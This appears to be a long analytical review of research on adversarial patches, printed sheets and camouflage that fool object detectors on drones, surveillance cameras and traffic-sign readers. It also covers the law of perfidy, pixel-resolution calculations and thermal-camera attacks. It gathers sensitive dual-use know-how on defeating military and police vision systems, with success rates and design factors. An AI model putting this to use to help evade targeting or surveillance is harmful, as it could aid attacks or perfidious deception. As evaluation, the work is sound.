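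The many overlapping boxes round a vehicle cause a second difficulty. Non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, compares only boxes with the same label. If 124 boxes round a car change to "bus" and one high-confidence box stays "car", both labels appear on the screen. Shapira and colleagues call this a double detection. On a battlefield it could ruin the deception, because a weapon programmed to target hostile tanks would still detect one.

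Their program therefore follows every box that overlaps the original car, whatever its current label. When they followed only the boxes still labelled "car", as earlier hiding attacks had done with people, the share of cars relabelled in digital tests fell from 94.6% to 55.3%, and double detections rose from 12.2% to 42.6%.

For the physical test, they printed the patch on paper, put it on two remote-controlled toy cars, one red and one white, and filmed them. Each video lasted three to four seconds, or about 80 frames.

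| Patch | Labelled "bus" | Labelled both "car" and "bus" |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours, on the bonnet | 3.7% | 0% |
| Optimised, on the bonnet | 95.9% | 7.5% |
| Optimised, on the boot | 83% | 20.8% |
| Optimised, on the door | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| Optimised, stretched wider | 93.6% | 21.8% |
| Optimised, made narrower | 72.6% | 15.3% |

The random colours used as a control can disturb a detector, but they rarely make it report a car as a bus, so nearly all of the 95.9% must come from the optimisation. The two percentages in that row add up to more than 100, so some frames in which the detector reported both a car and a bus also count as successes. The detector reported a bus and no car in between 88% and 93% of frames.

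The test was small, with two toy cars in a few short videos. It also used YOLOv5s, the same detector the group had optimised the patch against. The paper links to a short video of a real car but gives no success rate for it.

The digital tests on traffic footage show how much the attack depends on knowing the model. The table gives the percentage of cars that each detector labelled "bus".

| Patch optimised against | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | Faster R-CNN |
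|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random colours) | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| YOLOv5s | 9.7 | 10.4 | 94.6 | 47.8 |
| All three YOLO versions | 77.8 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 56.9 |

The YOLOv5s patch did only a little better than random colours against two closely related versions of the detector. Optimising against all three versions made the patch much more effective against them. Faster R-CNN, the only detector in the last row that the patch had not been optimised against, labelled 57% of the cars as buses, but the rate of double detections was 45%. Liu and colleagues' camouflage, which only had to lower one score, succeeded against unseen detectors about 80% of the time. The comparison is rough, since theirs was a newer method that covered a whole car, but it fits the expectation that attacks meant to cause a specific error transfer less well than attacks meant to cause any error.

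### No published swap of friend and enemy

A limited search, which did not cover work from 2025 and 2026, found no physical test in which a pattern made a detector label an enemy military vehicle as friendly, or the reverse. Yu and Chopra's scale-model experiment did use military vehicles, but the Bradley and the M1064 mortar carrier are both American, so a model that confused them would have mistaken the vehicle's type, not its side.

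Cars and buses are also an easier pair in one respect. Public collections contain thousands of photographs of each, and the two look different, so a detector learns clear features of a bus that a patch can imitate. "Russian T-72" and "Ukrainian T-72" would share almost all their features. This resemblance might help an attacker, because a small change could be enough to change the label, but it would also make the label unreliable even without an attack.

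### Camouflage, perfidy and enemy markings

A pattern that works may still be illegal. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, which binds Russia and Ukraine but not the United States. Article 37 permits ruses of war and names camouflage and decoys as examples. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law requires him to protect someone, with intent to betray that trust. Its examples of perfidy include a false surrender and "the feigning of civilian, non-combatant status".

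Kwik compares hiding a tank from a detector to camouflage. Making the detector label the tank as a civilian lorry or a Red Cross vehicle is legally more doubtful, even though the drone does not fire in either case. What the crew does next also matters, because Article 37 bans perfidy only as a way to kill, injure or capture. A disguised tank that only drove away would fall outside that ban, though Kwik still calls such conduct "simple perfidy" and thinks it damages the law's protections.

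The false signal must also concern legal protection. According to the University of Birmingham's *Mistakes, Machines and Misinformation*, Iraqi tanks in the Gulf War approached with their turrets pointing backwards and turned them round just before attacking. This was a legitimate ruse because a reversed turret is not a recognised sign of surrender.

An adversarial pattern raises a harder problem, because a person looking at it sees only blotches. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, discusses a related case in which an officer's pacemaker accepts malware as a genuine update and the malware kills him. Most of the manual's experts thought that deceiving the device was enough for perfidy. The others held that confidence "presupposes human involvement".

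Price (2020) defends the minority view in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. He argues from the wording that an adversary is someone who can be killed, injured or captured, and that computers process information but believe nothing. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime likewise refers to the confidence of "one or more persons". Price also sees no need to extend the rule, because other rules already protect medical systems and civilians and prohibit the misuse of emblems.

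The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by White, Kwik and Velenczei, reaches the opposite conclusion. They argue that if software classifies a convoy as medical and therefore doesn't fire, it has relied on the signal in the legally relevant sense. They explicitly apply this to patterns and apparent noise that only a machine can interpret, provided the attacker intended the deception and people are harmed. Their main argument is that allowing such deception would give armies a reason to make their systems ignore protective signs, because the more faithfully a system is trained to spare ambulances, the easier it is to exploit.

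The dispute is over whether Article 37 protects a person's trust or the reliability of the signals that make armies hold their fire. Kwik's position has changed. In 2024 he preferred the view that only a human can be deceived, though he thought the case for perfidy was stronger where an operator cancels a strike because of a false label. He also noted that intent is easier to establish when an army aims for the label "civilian" than when it wants any label except "soldier" and gets "civilian" by accident.

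CCDCOE concludes that disguising a vehicle as the enemy's is not perfidy, because the law of war does not protect soldiers from fire by their own side. But Article 39 forbids using an enemy's flags, military emblems, insignia or uniforms during attacks, or to shield or assist military operations. Painting a Russian Z on a Ukrainian tank before an assault would raise this problem. Some states, including Canada, accept only the part of the ban that covers attacks.

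The famous acquittal of Otto Skorzeny by an American military court in 1947 supports the opposite view. Skorzeny was a German officer whose men had worn US uniforms behind American lines in the Ardennes, and his brigade had also disguised Panther tanks as American vehicles. Commentators quoted by the Case Matrix Network say the case can't serve as a standard, partly because the analysis of it ignored the origins of the older treaty rule on enemy uniforms.

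It is also unsettled whether the Article 39 rule covers signals meant for machines. CCDCOE describes a narrow reading in which the rule covers only concrete visual objects, so an army may use its enemy's codes and passwords. The broader reading includes electronic symbols that people see on a screen and understand as one side's mark. CCDCOE discusses hacked data, not paint, and neither reading directly resolves the case of a meaningless pattern that makes the enemy's own software display a friendly symbol.

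The ban on misusing the red cross and similar protective signs is stricter. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Kwik and Wiese, describes the ban as absolute, meaning that the misuse itself is the violation, so it probably makes no difference whether the sign deceives a person or a machine. It is still unsettled what counts as such a sign in digital form, because the drafters had physical objects in mind.

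In Kwik's 2024 framework, an army that uses a pattern to make the enemy's weapons fire on the enemy's own troops is itself carrying out an attack. It then has to check the target, weigh the likely harm to civilians and take precautions, just as if it had fired the weapon. An army that uses a pattern only to hide a vehicle normally has no such duties.

Protective signs could also become harder to fake. The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a digital emblem that carries a certificate, and *A next generation protective emblem* proposes an encrypted, authenticated signal for autonomous warfare. If a weapon required such a signal before classifying a vehicle as medical, paint alone would not be enough to disguise one as an ambulance, but the weapon would also fail to recognise a real ambulance with a broken transmitter.

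## Tests with real vehicles, drones and distance

Whether an army wants to hide a vehicle or have it mislabelled, the enemy's camera has to record the pattern in enough detail for it to work. The number of pixels across a pattern depends on its width w, its distance d, the camera's horizontal field of view θ, and the number of pixels N across the whole picture. At distance d the picture takes in a strip 2d tan(θ/2) wide, so a pattern that faces the camera spans

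$$n = \frac{w\,N}{2d\,\tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels. Take the paper sheet, 1.19 metres wide, that Du and colleagues put on car roofs, and a drone camera with an 84-degree view and 1,920 pixels across. From 30 metres the picture is 54 metres wide, which leaves 42 pixels for the sheet. The table gives the same calculation for other distances and lenses, and for a car 4.5 metres long.

| Distance | Field of view | Pixels across the sheet | Pixels along the car |
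|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 84° | 42 | 160 |
| 120 m | 84° | 11 | 40 |
| 7,600 m | 84° | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 m | 5° | 26 | 99 |
| 7,600 m | 1° | 17 | 65 |

From 7,600 metres, the sheet gets about a sixth of a pixel with the wide lens. The whole car is then smaller than a pixel, so no detector could find it, with or without a pattern, and nobody would use that lens for surveillance from that height. With a one-degree lens, the sheet gets more pixels from 7,600 metres than it does with the wide lens from 120 metres. The resolution on the target matters, not the distance itself, although haze, vibration and turbulent air also blur pictures taken from far away.

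A longer lens enlarges the car and the sheet together, so the sheet always appears about a quarter as long as the car. This puts the attacker at a disadvantage when a detector can recognise vehicles that appear very small. In satellite images with 30 cm pixels, a car is 15 pixels long and the sheet measures about 4 by 3 pixels, too few for a detailed pattern.

The detector may also receive fewer pixels than the camera recorded. In their digital tests, Woo and Lee padded each picture to a square and shrank it to 256 by 256 pixels before running the detector. Shrinking a frame 1,920 pixels wide in the same way would reduce a sheet 42 pixels across to fewer than 6.

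### RAND's trial in the desert

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested printed patches on a Jeep Wrangler in the high desert of California. A professional photographer followed the Jeep with a drone as it drove between cabins, trees and brush. The drone flew at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) and shot most of the footage from that height. Their technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, lists 22 video sequences, all but one 1,920 pixels wide. The sun was bright enough to cause glare, and the Jeep raised clouds of dust.

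The researchers attacked three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN and assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of each. They had trained one on satellite images from the public xView collection, one on photographs of cars taken from aircraft, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee in a desert. They made the patches with a 2019 method that raises the detector's total loss, which can increase through any kind of error, including false detections. The vehicle-hiding attacks described earlier mostly lower the score of the box around the vehicle.

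They first inserted the patches digitally into each detector's test images. The table gives mAP before the slash and average recall, with up to 100 boxes per image, after it. The random patches are a control.

| Patch | Satellite images | Aircraft images | Humvee images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Small, random | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
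| Small, optimised | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| Large, random | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Large, optimised | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues say that the digital attacks reduced detection rates to nearly zero. By "detection rate" they mean mAP, which did fall to 0.02 or less with the large patches. In the aircraft images the detector missed nearly all the cars, and recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01. But in the Humvee images recall hardly changed, so the detector still drew a good box around the Humvee nearly as often as before. mAP fell there probably because false boxes on the patch ranked above the correct one. An operator might then have seen a cluster of Humvees rather than an empty desert.

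The researchers acknowledge that such a patch makes little practical sense on the vehicle it is supposed to hide, since it replaces one detection with several. They attached patches to the Jeep anyway because that let them film many backgrounds, and they also laid some on the ground along its route. They printed the main patches on sheets of matte paper 4 feet (1.2 metres) square and also tried smaller ones on office paper and fabric.

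The RAND group's two publications describe the outcome differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, patches on the Jeep made the detectors treat it as two objects from a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), instead of drawing one box round the whole vehicle. The effect stopped above that height because the camera could no longer distinguish the patterns. But *Empirical Evaluation* reports that the group could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended", and that the printed patches caused neither false detections nor missed ones. The group may not have counted a split Jeep as a patch working as intended, but detecting one vehicle as two would still be an error, so the accounts do not fully agree. The patches did not hide the Jeep in either account, and a split Jeep at 100 feet is weak evidence that they would work below that height.

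### Why the printed patches failed

The researchers checked their own work for mistakes by photographing the prints close up with a phone. The satellite-image detector reported many objects that were not there, but none in a photograph of a white wall, so the prints were not defective. A patch also worked when the researchers inserted it into pictures of the desert with software. But the false detections on the patches disappeared in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached. The researchers suspected that the cause was the size of the patches in the picture and the light.

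The printed patch's size is a good explanation for the result. The small patch for the satellite-image detector measured 160 by 160 pixels, which at 30 cm per pixel would span 48 metres on the ground. The researchers printed it 1.2 metres wide, a fortieth of that. In a separate digital test, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect. If the drone's camera had an 84-degree view, the printed patch would have been about 43 pixels wide from 100 feet, roughly a quarter of the width they had optimised it for.

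The camera was also farther from the Jeep than its height suggests. The RAND report gives a height of 400 feet and a horizontal distance of about 1,300 feet for the experiment. At that point, the camera is 415 metres from the Jeep and 17 degrees above the horizon. Through the same wide lens, a patch on the roof would measure about 3 pixels by 1.

EOT, the method behind the turtle, was designed to solve this problem, but the group used it for only one patch, optimised for sizes between half and double the original. That patch did no better, but it was printed at far less than half the original size, so the trial barely tested EOT. Most of the trial therefore shows that a pattern made for one size fails at another, which Athalye and Sutskever had already found with pictures of a cat.

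None of the detectors had a "Jeep" class, so the researchers counted any box round the vehicle as a detection, whatever its label. Two detectors labelled the Jeep as some kind of vehicle, but the satellite-image detector often called it a building. That detector had an mAP of only 0.05 on its own test images, compared with about 0.22 for the baseline model published by the xView competition organisers. Without patches, all three detectors still located the Jeep in most frames, so there were detections for the patches to disrupt.

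The group defends its use of imperfect detectors by arguing that many real users will run lightly adapted models in places unlike their training images. This is a fair point, and attackers may also have to optimise a pattern without pictures of the place where they will use it. But using imperfect detectors makes the failure harder to interpret. The researchers trained each detector for no more than eight hours on one graphics card and tested one kind of attack. They suspect that it would still be very difficult to make patches work with far greater resources, but they call this conjecture and do not claim that every physical attack on overhead detectors would fail.

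### Printed sheets from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier, calling physical attacks "a realistic threat". They attacked a YOLOv3 car detector with full knowledge of the model. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They put printed sheets on the roofs of a grey, a white and a blue car, and in the side street they also laid strips on the ground around the grey and white cars.

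For each set-up, they reported a score ratio, which is the car's average objectness score in video with the pattern divided by its average in video without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the score fell by three quarters. These are all 11 results.

| Place and height | Car | Pattern | Conditions | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.343 |
| | Grey | Roof | Standing, sun | 0.251 |
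| | Grey | Roof | Standing, shade | 0.255 |
| | Grey | Ground strips | Standing, sun | 0.429 |
| | White | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.286 |
| | White | Roof | Standing, sun | 0.285 |
| | White | Roof | Standing, shade | 0.197 |
| | White | Ground strips | Standing, sun | 0.748 |
| Car park, 60 m | Grey | Roof | Standing, sun | 0.509 |
| | Blue | Roof | Standing, shade | 0.208 |
| | White | Roof | Standing, sun | 0.746 |

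In the side street, the roof sheets cut the score by 66% to 80% and worked almost as well on moving cars as on stationary ones. The car-park results were more mixed. For the grey and white cars, which stood in the sun in both places, the cut fell from 75% to 49% and from 72% to 25%, respectively. The extra 20 metres of height may be the reason, but the camera and surroundings also changed, and Du and colleagues optimised a separate pattern for each place, so two cars are too few to separate these causes.

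The printed trial in Woo and Lee (2026) is the same one that Du and colleagues reported. Woo and Lee's table of physical results credits Du and colleagues and contains the same 11 ratios. The two places, heights, car colours and frame totals (5,225 for the side street and 2,126 for the car park) also match. Their abstract gives a range of 0.197 to 0.343 for the roof sheet, which leaves out the two weakest roof results, 0.509 and 0.746, both from the car park. Only their digital tests are new, so the evidence here for printed patches against this kind of overhead detector still comes from three cars filmed in 2021 or earlier.

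### The missing printed control

In their physical trial, Du and colleagues compared cars carrying an optimised print with cars carrying no print. They tested random patterns only in software, so the trial can't separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of putting any bright sheet on a roof.

As a rough comparison, a random pattern on the roof cut the average score by 51% in digital tests on pictures of the car park, and the optimised one cut it by 88%. The printed sheets in the same car park cut it by 49% for the grey car and 25% for the white one, no more than the random pattern did digitally. There is no good evidence that optimisation helped with these two cars. The same is true of the strips around the white car, which cut its score by 25%, compared with 22% for random strips in the digital test.

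The roof sheets in the side street are stronger evidence. They lowered the score by at least 66%, while a random pattern in the digital version of that test lowered it by 29%. A printed random sheet might have lowered the score more than the digital one did, for example by reflecting the sun, but its effect would have had to be more than twice as large to account for the result.

### From a lower score to a missed car

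A detector can still find a car when the score ratio is low. If a car usually scores 0.92, the white car's car-park ratio of 0.746 reduces that to an average of 0.69, so a detector with a threshold of 0.50 would normally still report it. The grey car's ratio of 0.509 reduces it to 0.47, just below the threshold.

An average score of 0.47 can come from very different videos. If the score is close to 0.47 in every frame, the detector never reports the car. But the score could also be 0.90 in half the frames and 0.04 in the rest, so the detector would report the car half the time and a drone operator would easily find it.

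Du and colleagues therefore also defined a normalised detection rate. For a chosen threshold, it is the share of frames in which the detector finds the car with the pattern, divided by the share in which it finds the car without the pattern. If the detector finds an ordinary car in 95% of frames and the same car with a roof sheet in 19%, the rate is 0.2. Du and colleagues plotted the roof sheets' rate against the threshold, and the curves differ considerably between the three cars. The detector gave the blue car a lower score even without a sheet, so a smaller reduction was enough to push it below a given threshold.

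### Why the two trials disagree

The results of the two trials are compatible, because Du and colleagues gave their attack several advantages that RAND's lacked. They optimised the patterns on 780 photographs of the side street and 500 of the car park, the two places where they later tested them. They matched the digital pattern to the size of the printed sheet and varied its size, rotation, brightness and contrast during optimisation. They also optimised the patterns to lower the objectness score directly, rather than to cause any kind of error.

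The difference in height probably matters less than it seems. The car park test used a 24 mm lens, which on that camera covers about 59 metres of ground from a height of 60 metres. The sheet would be about 39 pixels wide in a picture 1,920 pixels across, almost as large as in the wide-angle example from 30 metres. RAND filmed mostly from twice that height.

The trial with Du's cars is the better guide for a launcher that stays in one yard for weeks, because an army can photograph the yard from above and tune a pattern to it, though it would still need the enemy's detector or a good substitute. A tank that moves between villages and fields is closer to RAND's Jeep, since its crew can't know the background, the camera or the viewing angle in advance.

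### Military vehicles at one to four and a half kilometres

A study from TNO, which also tested the aircraft patches, seems to show that distance is no obstacle. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) used a public collection of videos made for developing target recognition. The videos show nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a self-propelled gun, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each drove in a circle 100 metres across while visible-light and thermal cameras filmed it from between 1,000 and 5,000 metres away. The researchers used the footage filmed from up to 4,500 metres.

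They trained YOLOv3 on this material and then computed one faint noise pattern meant to stop the model from detecting anything. The pattern covers the entire frame and changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels, which an untrained viewer would hardly notice. To test the effect of distance, they optimised the pattern only on thermal daytime footage from 1,500 metres and then added it to footage from other distances.

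| Distance | mAP without the noise | mAP with the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The controls are good. Random noise of the same strength lowered the average mAP by less than 1%, and the optimised noise with its pixels shuffled lowered it by 16%, so nearly all of the effect comes from the arrangement. The optimised noise lowered mAP by 89% on average. (The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95%, but the median of these seven results is 90%.)

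The noise also worked on vehicles that the researchers had not used to compute it. A new pattern, optimised on visible-light footage of only the BMP-2 and the SUV, lowered mAP for the T-72 from 0.93 to 0.20 and the average for the seven remaining vehicles from 0.70 to 0.19. But the patterns transferred poorly between cameras. The visible-light pattern lowered mAP by only 7% on thermal daytime footage and 2% on thermal night footage, against detectors trained for those cameras.

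None of this shows that paint on a tank would work at 4 kilometres. Software added the noise after the camera had recorded the scene, so the noise was equally strong and detailed at every distance. A painted pattern at 4,000 metres spans only a quarter as many pixels in each direction as it does at 1,000 metres. Paint can also change only the pixels that the vehicle occupies, while the noise changed those and all the pixels around them.

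The attacker would also need access to the enemy's camera or its video stream. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that someone might gain it during maintenance or a software update, and they consider a successful attack unlikely but potentially severe. Their study is about hacking a sensor, but its most useful result for camouflage may be in the middle column of the table, where distance alone reduced the detector's mAP from 0.86 to 0.10.

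### The Toyota and the Flock camera

TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports an August 2026 test against a commercial system already in use. Bill Swearingen, who runs a project called noRecognition, worked with the car channel Donut Media to cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drive it past a Flock camera. Flock's cameras stand beside American roads and read the number plates of passing cars. Swearingen said, "We proved it was effective."

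According to Bitdefender, a security company, the camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing. Carscoops (2026) adds that the system had detected the Yaris without the wrap. If these accounts are right, a physical pattern on a full-size car defeated a system already in use. None of the vehicle tests described so far had attempted this.

It is less clear how much Swearingen knew about the target. He developed his patterns with a program that paints a pattern, tests it against detection software and adjusts it whenever the software still recognises the object. He said the patterns defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. According to TechSpot, these included software used in systems associated with Flock's plate readers. The test may have been a true black-box attack, or he may have developed the pattern against a model closely related to Flock's own.

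Most of the evidence that the pattern works comes from its maker, whose project also makes patterns for clothing. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, more cautiously describes the patterns as able to hinder some surveillance algorithms. A single missing log entry could have other causes, such as a poor view of the plate. A convincing trial would need many passes with and without the wrap, and some with an equally bright but unoptimised wrap.

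The result is also weak evidence about drones, because a plate reader works at close range. An American number plate is about 30 cm wide, and it must span perhaps 100 pixels for software to read it reliably. At that resolution, the rear of the Yaris is more than 500 pixels wide. The car in the wide-angle example is only 40 pixels long from 120 metres. The plate reader's camera is also fixed and films every car from nearly the same direction. The wrap has drawbacks that a tank crew would recognise, since it covers the side windows and makes the car easy for people to spot.

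### Patches as large as football fields

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their trial that an enemy would plausibly need patches at least as large as football fields for the method to work at real surveillance distances. They considered the method feasible only for targets that rarely move, and ruled out putting patches on the roof of a mobile vehicle or working them into its camouflage paint.

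Their example is an aircraft at 25,000 feet (7,600 metres) and 250 kilometres from the target. They do not show how they arrived at the football field, but simple scaling gives even larger sizes. If a camera can just resolve a patch 4 feet wide from 100 feet, the patch would have to be 1,000 feet (305 metres) wide at 25,000 feet and about 10 kilometres wide at 250 kilometres. But that camera could not resolve a vehicle at those distances either. With a lens that shows the vehicle as 40 pixels long, a sheet on the vehicle's roof can again be about 11 pixels wide if the aircraft is overhead.

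The football field comparison may instead come from the size of the patches. In the satellite images, RAND's digital patches covered squares of ground 48 and 96 metres wide, and an American football field measures about 110 by 49 metres. But the patches were this big because RAND chose to make them 160 and 320 pixels wide, and smaller ones could also work. In Adhikari and colleagues' digital tests, a patch a tenth as wide as the box around an aircraft cut the detector's average precision by more than half.

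A pattern the size of a football field, laid flat on the ground, would not help much in RAND's example. Seen from the target, the aircraft would be less than 2 degrees above the horizon, so the pattern would appear to have at most about 3% of the area it would have from directly overhead at the same distance. A pattern on the side of the vehicle would work better for the attacker.

There is still a sound argument for the claim. Zhang and colleagues recommend training a detector to recognise vehicles from very few pixels, which leave too little detail for a patch of practical size to work. They also suggest running several detectors on the same picture at different scales, since a pattern that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. In their own test, shrinking a patch by about a tenth removed its effect, which supports this advice for patches made for a single size. The result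 is weaker evidence that the advice would work against patterns optimised over a range of sizes. Running several detectors also takes more computing power, which a cheap drone may not have.

Camouflage over the whole vehicle partly avoids the size limit because it covers as many pixels as the vehicle does. But a vehicle 15 pixels long can show only a coarse pattern, and the physical tests of camouflage did not use vehicles that small in the image. Lou and colleagues, for instance, photographed their model car from the equivalent of 5 to 12 metres.

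The claim fits an attack drone least well, because the drone has to come close. With the 84-degree camera from the start of this section, the approach looks like this:

| Distance to the vehicle | Pixels along the car | Pixels across the sheet | Time to impact at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 16 | 4 | 15 s |
| 100 m | 48 | 13 | 5 s |
| 30 m | 160 | 42 | 1.5 s |
| 10 m | 480 | 127 | 0.5 s |

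A sheet of the size that Du and colleagues printed would be large enough in the drone's picture during the last part of the flight, provided that it faced the camera. But if the pattern has to be about 40 pixels wide, roughly what it was in Du's car park, it starts to work only a second and a half before impact, when the drone is already on course to hit the car. Software that finds its own targets might first detect the car from 300 metres, where the sheet is only 4 pixels wide. To prevent the attack, the pattern has to work while the vehicle is still small in the picture. Later, it can interrupt the attack only by making the drone lose a target it is already following.

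## Video, thermal cameras, radar and human review

A camera recording 30 frames a second takes 150 pictures in the last five seconds of a drone's approach. Fooling the recognition software in just one of them achieves very little, because the software can recognise the vehicle in the next.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues at RAND calculated what would happen if a pattern hid a moving vehicle in 99% of frames, far more than their own patches achieved. At 30 frames a second, the other 1% comes to 0.3 detections a second, or one every 3.3 seconds on average. If the pattern works in each frame with probability p, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for t seconds is

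$$P(\text{hidden for } t \text{ seconds}) = p^{30t}$$

With p at 0.99, that chance is 74% for one second, 22% for five seconds and 5% for ten.

Zhang and colleagues think one detection every 3.3 seconds is enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to track the vehicle accurately. That depends on whether the algorithm acts on single detections. Detectors produce false alarms, so tracking software often waits for several detections close together before it reports a new object. If the software required three detections within five frames, it would report a vehicle that the detector recognised in a random 1% of frames only about once every hour and a half. The majority vote across frames that Lu and colleagues recommended for road signs would almost never detect the vehicle, because the detector would miss it in nearly every frame.

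The RAND group's assumption that frames are independent, stated in a note, is also doubtful. A vehicle driving at 50 km/h moves 46 cm between two frames, so the camera's angle and the light barely change. If the pattern fails in one frame, it will probably fail in the next. Suppose a pattern fails only from directly behind, and the camera is there 1% of the time. Over 100 minutes, the detector might then recognise the vehicle for one unbroken minute, which is long enough to establish a track. But a drone that attacks from the side in five seconds would never recognise it, whereas a calculation that assumes independence gives a 78% chance of at least one detection. RAND's figure is therefore more reliable for long surveillance than for a short attack.

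### Road signs that a car remembers

The best evidence on how commercial systems combine frames comes from cars that read traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. They reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and optimised each against two public detectors. Then they drove four recent car models past the signs at 5 mph, three times for each combination.

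Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector, 28 failed on every drive. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car on every drive. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for unseen research models.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored detected signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once.

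Suppose an approach gives the car m separate chances to register a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability f. The success rates for the whole approach are then

$$P_{hide} = f^m, \qquad P_{appear} = 1-(1-f)^m$$

If f is 0.5 and there are five chances, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign appears 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to printed stop-sign attacks. They filmed the attacks outdoors and used research detectors that the attacker knew completely. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each attack hid the sign, and the calculated rate for a whole approach to the sign.

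| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average of all distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach (calculated) | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

SIB never failed beyond 20 metres, but it failed in 43% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Against detectors the attacker did not know, its rate for hiding a sign over a whole approach was only 12.4%, compared with 64.2% for creating a false one.

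Memory can't fully explain the 28 failures, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The rates for whole approaches are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that each stretch of road is independent of the next.

A car can store a road sign's position because the sign doesn't move. Similarly, a single detection of a parked missile launcher in days of surveillance might be enough to send another sensor. But a tank may be 800 metres away after a minute. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most. At RAND's rate of one detection every 3.3 seconds, about 40% of the gaps would be longer than that, so the tracker would repeatedly lose the tank. Keeping detections for longer would help, but it would also preserve false ones, which an enemy could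 exploit with decoys.

### Why paint does little to a thermal camera

An ordinary camera records reflected light. A thermal camera, as *AdvDyn* (2026) explains, records infrared radiation with wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, which objects emit themselves. The total power that a square metre of surface emits is

$$M = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Paints of different colours usually have nearly the same emissivity, so a printed pattern at a uniform temperature almost disappears in a thermal image. Sunlight makes a partial exception, because it heats black areas more than white ones. Some earlier patches for both kinds of camera relied on such differences, according to Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, but they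 needed extreme contrasts, such as blocks of pure black and white, which people notice at once.

An attacker needs to change the surface's temperature or emissivity to get a strong effect. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, used aerogel, an insulating material that blocks much of the heat from the object behind it. Aerogel appears almost uniformly grey in a thermal image, so their program optimises the patch's outline and position instead of its colours. In digital tests, the patch hid 93.6% of pedestrians, compared with 60% for the same shape in random positions and 54% for ordinary shapes in the best position.

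They then filmed a vehicle with a real patch from different angles and distances. The detector missed it in 696 of 750 frames, or 92.8%. They compared the patched vehicle with an unpatched one, but not with one carrying an insulating patch of another shape. RAND calculated that detections in the other 54 frames would amount to about two a second in video at 30 frames per second.

*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, describes a white aerogel patch whose outline shows up in both ordinary and thermal images. A program makes small changes to the outline, checks the scores from both detectors and keeps the changes that lower them. It prioritizes the detector that is harder to fool, because simply adding the scores tended to defeat only the easier one. The attacker doesn't need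 the models' weights but does need to run both detectors many times.

The group filmed a vehicle with this patch for 200 frames at each distance.

| Distance | Frames in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 96.5% |
| 2 m | 93.5% |
| 3 m | 94.5% |
| 4 m | 91.5% |
| 5 m | 83.5% |

When they varied the angle, the rate was 93.5% from straight ahead and 80.5% to 81.5% from 30 degrees to either side.

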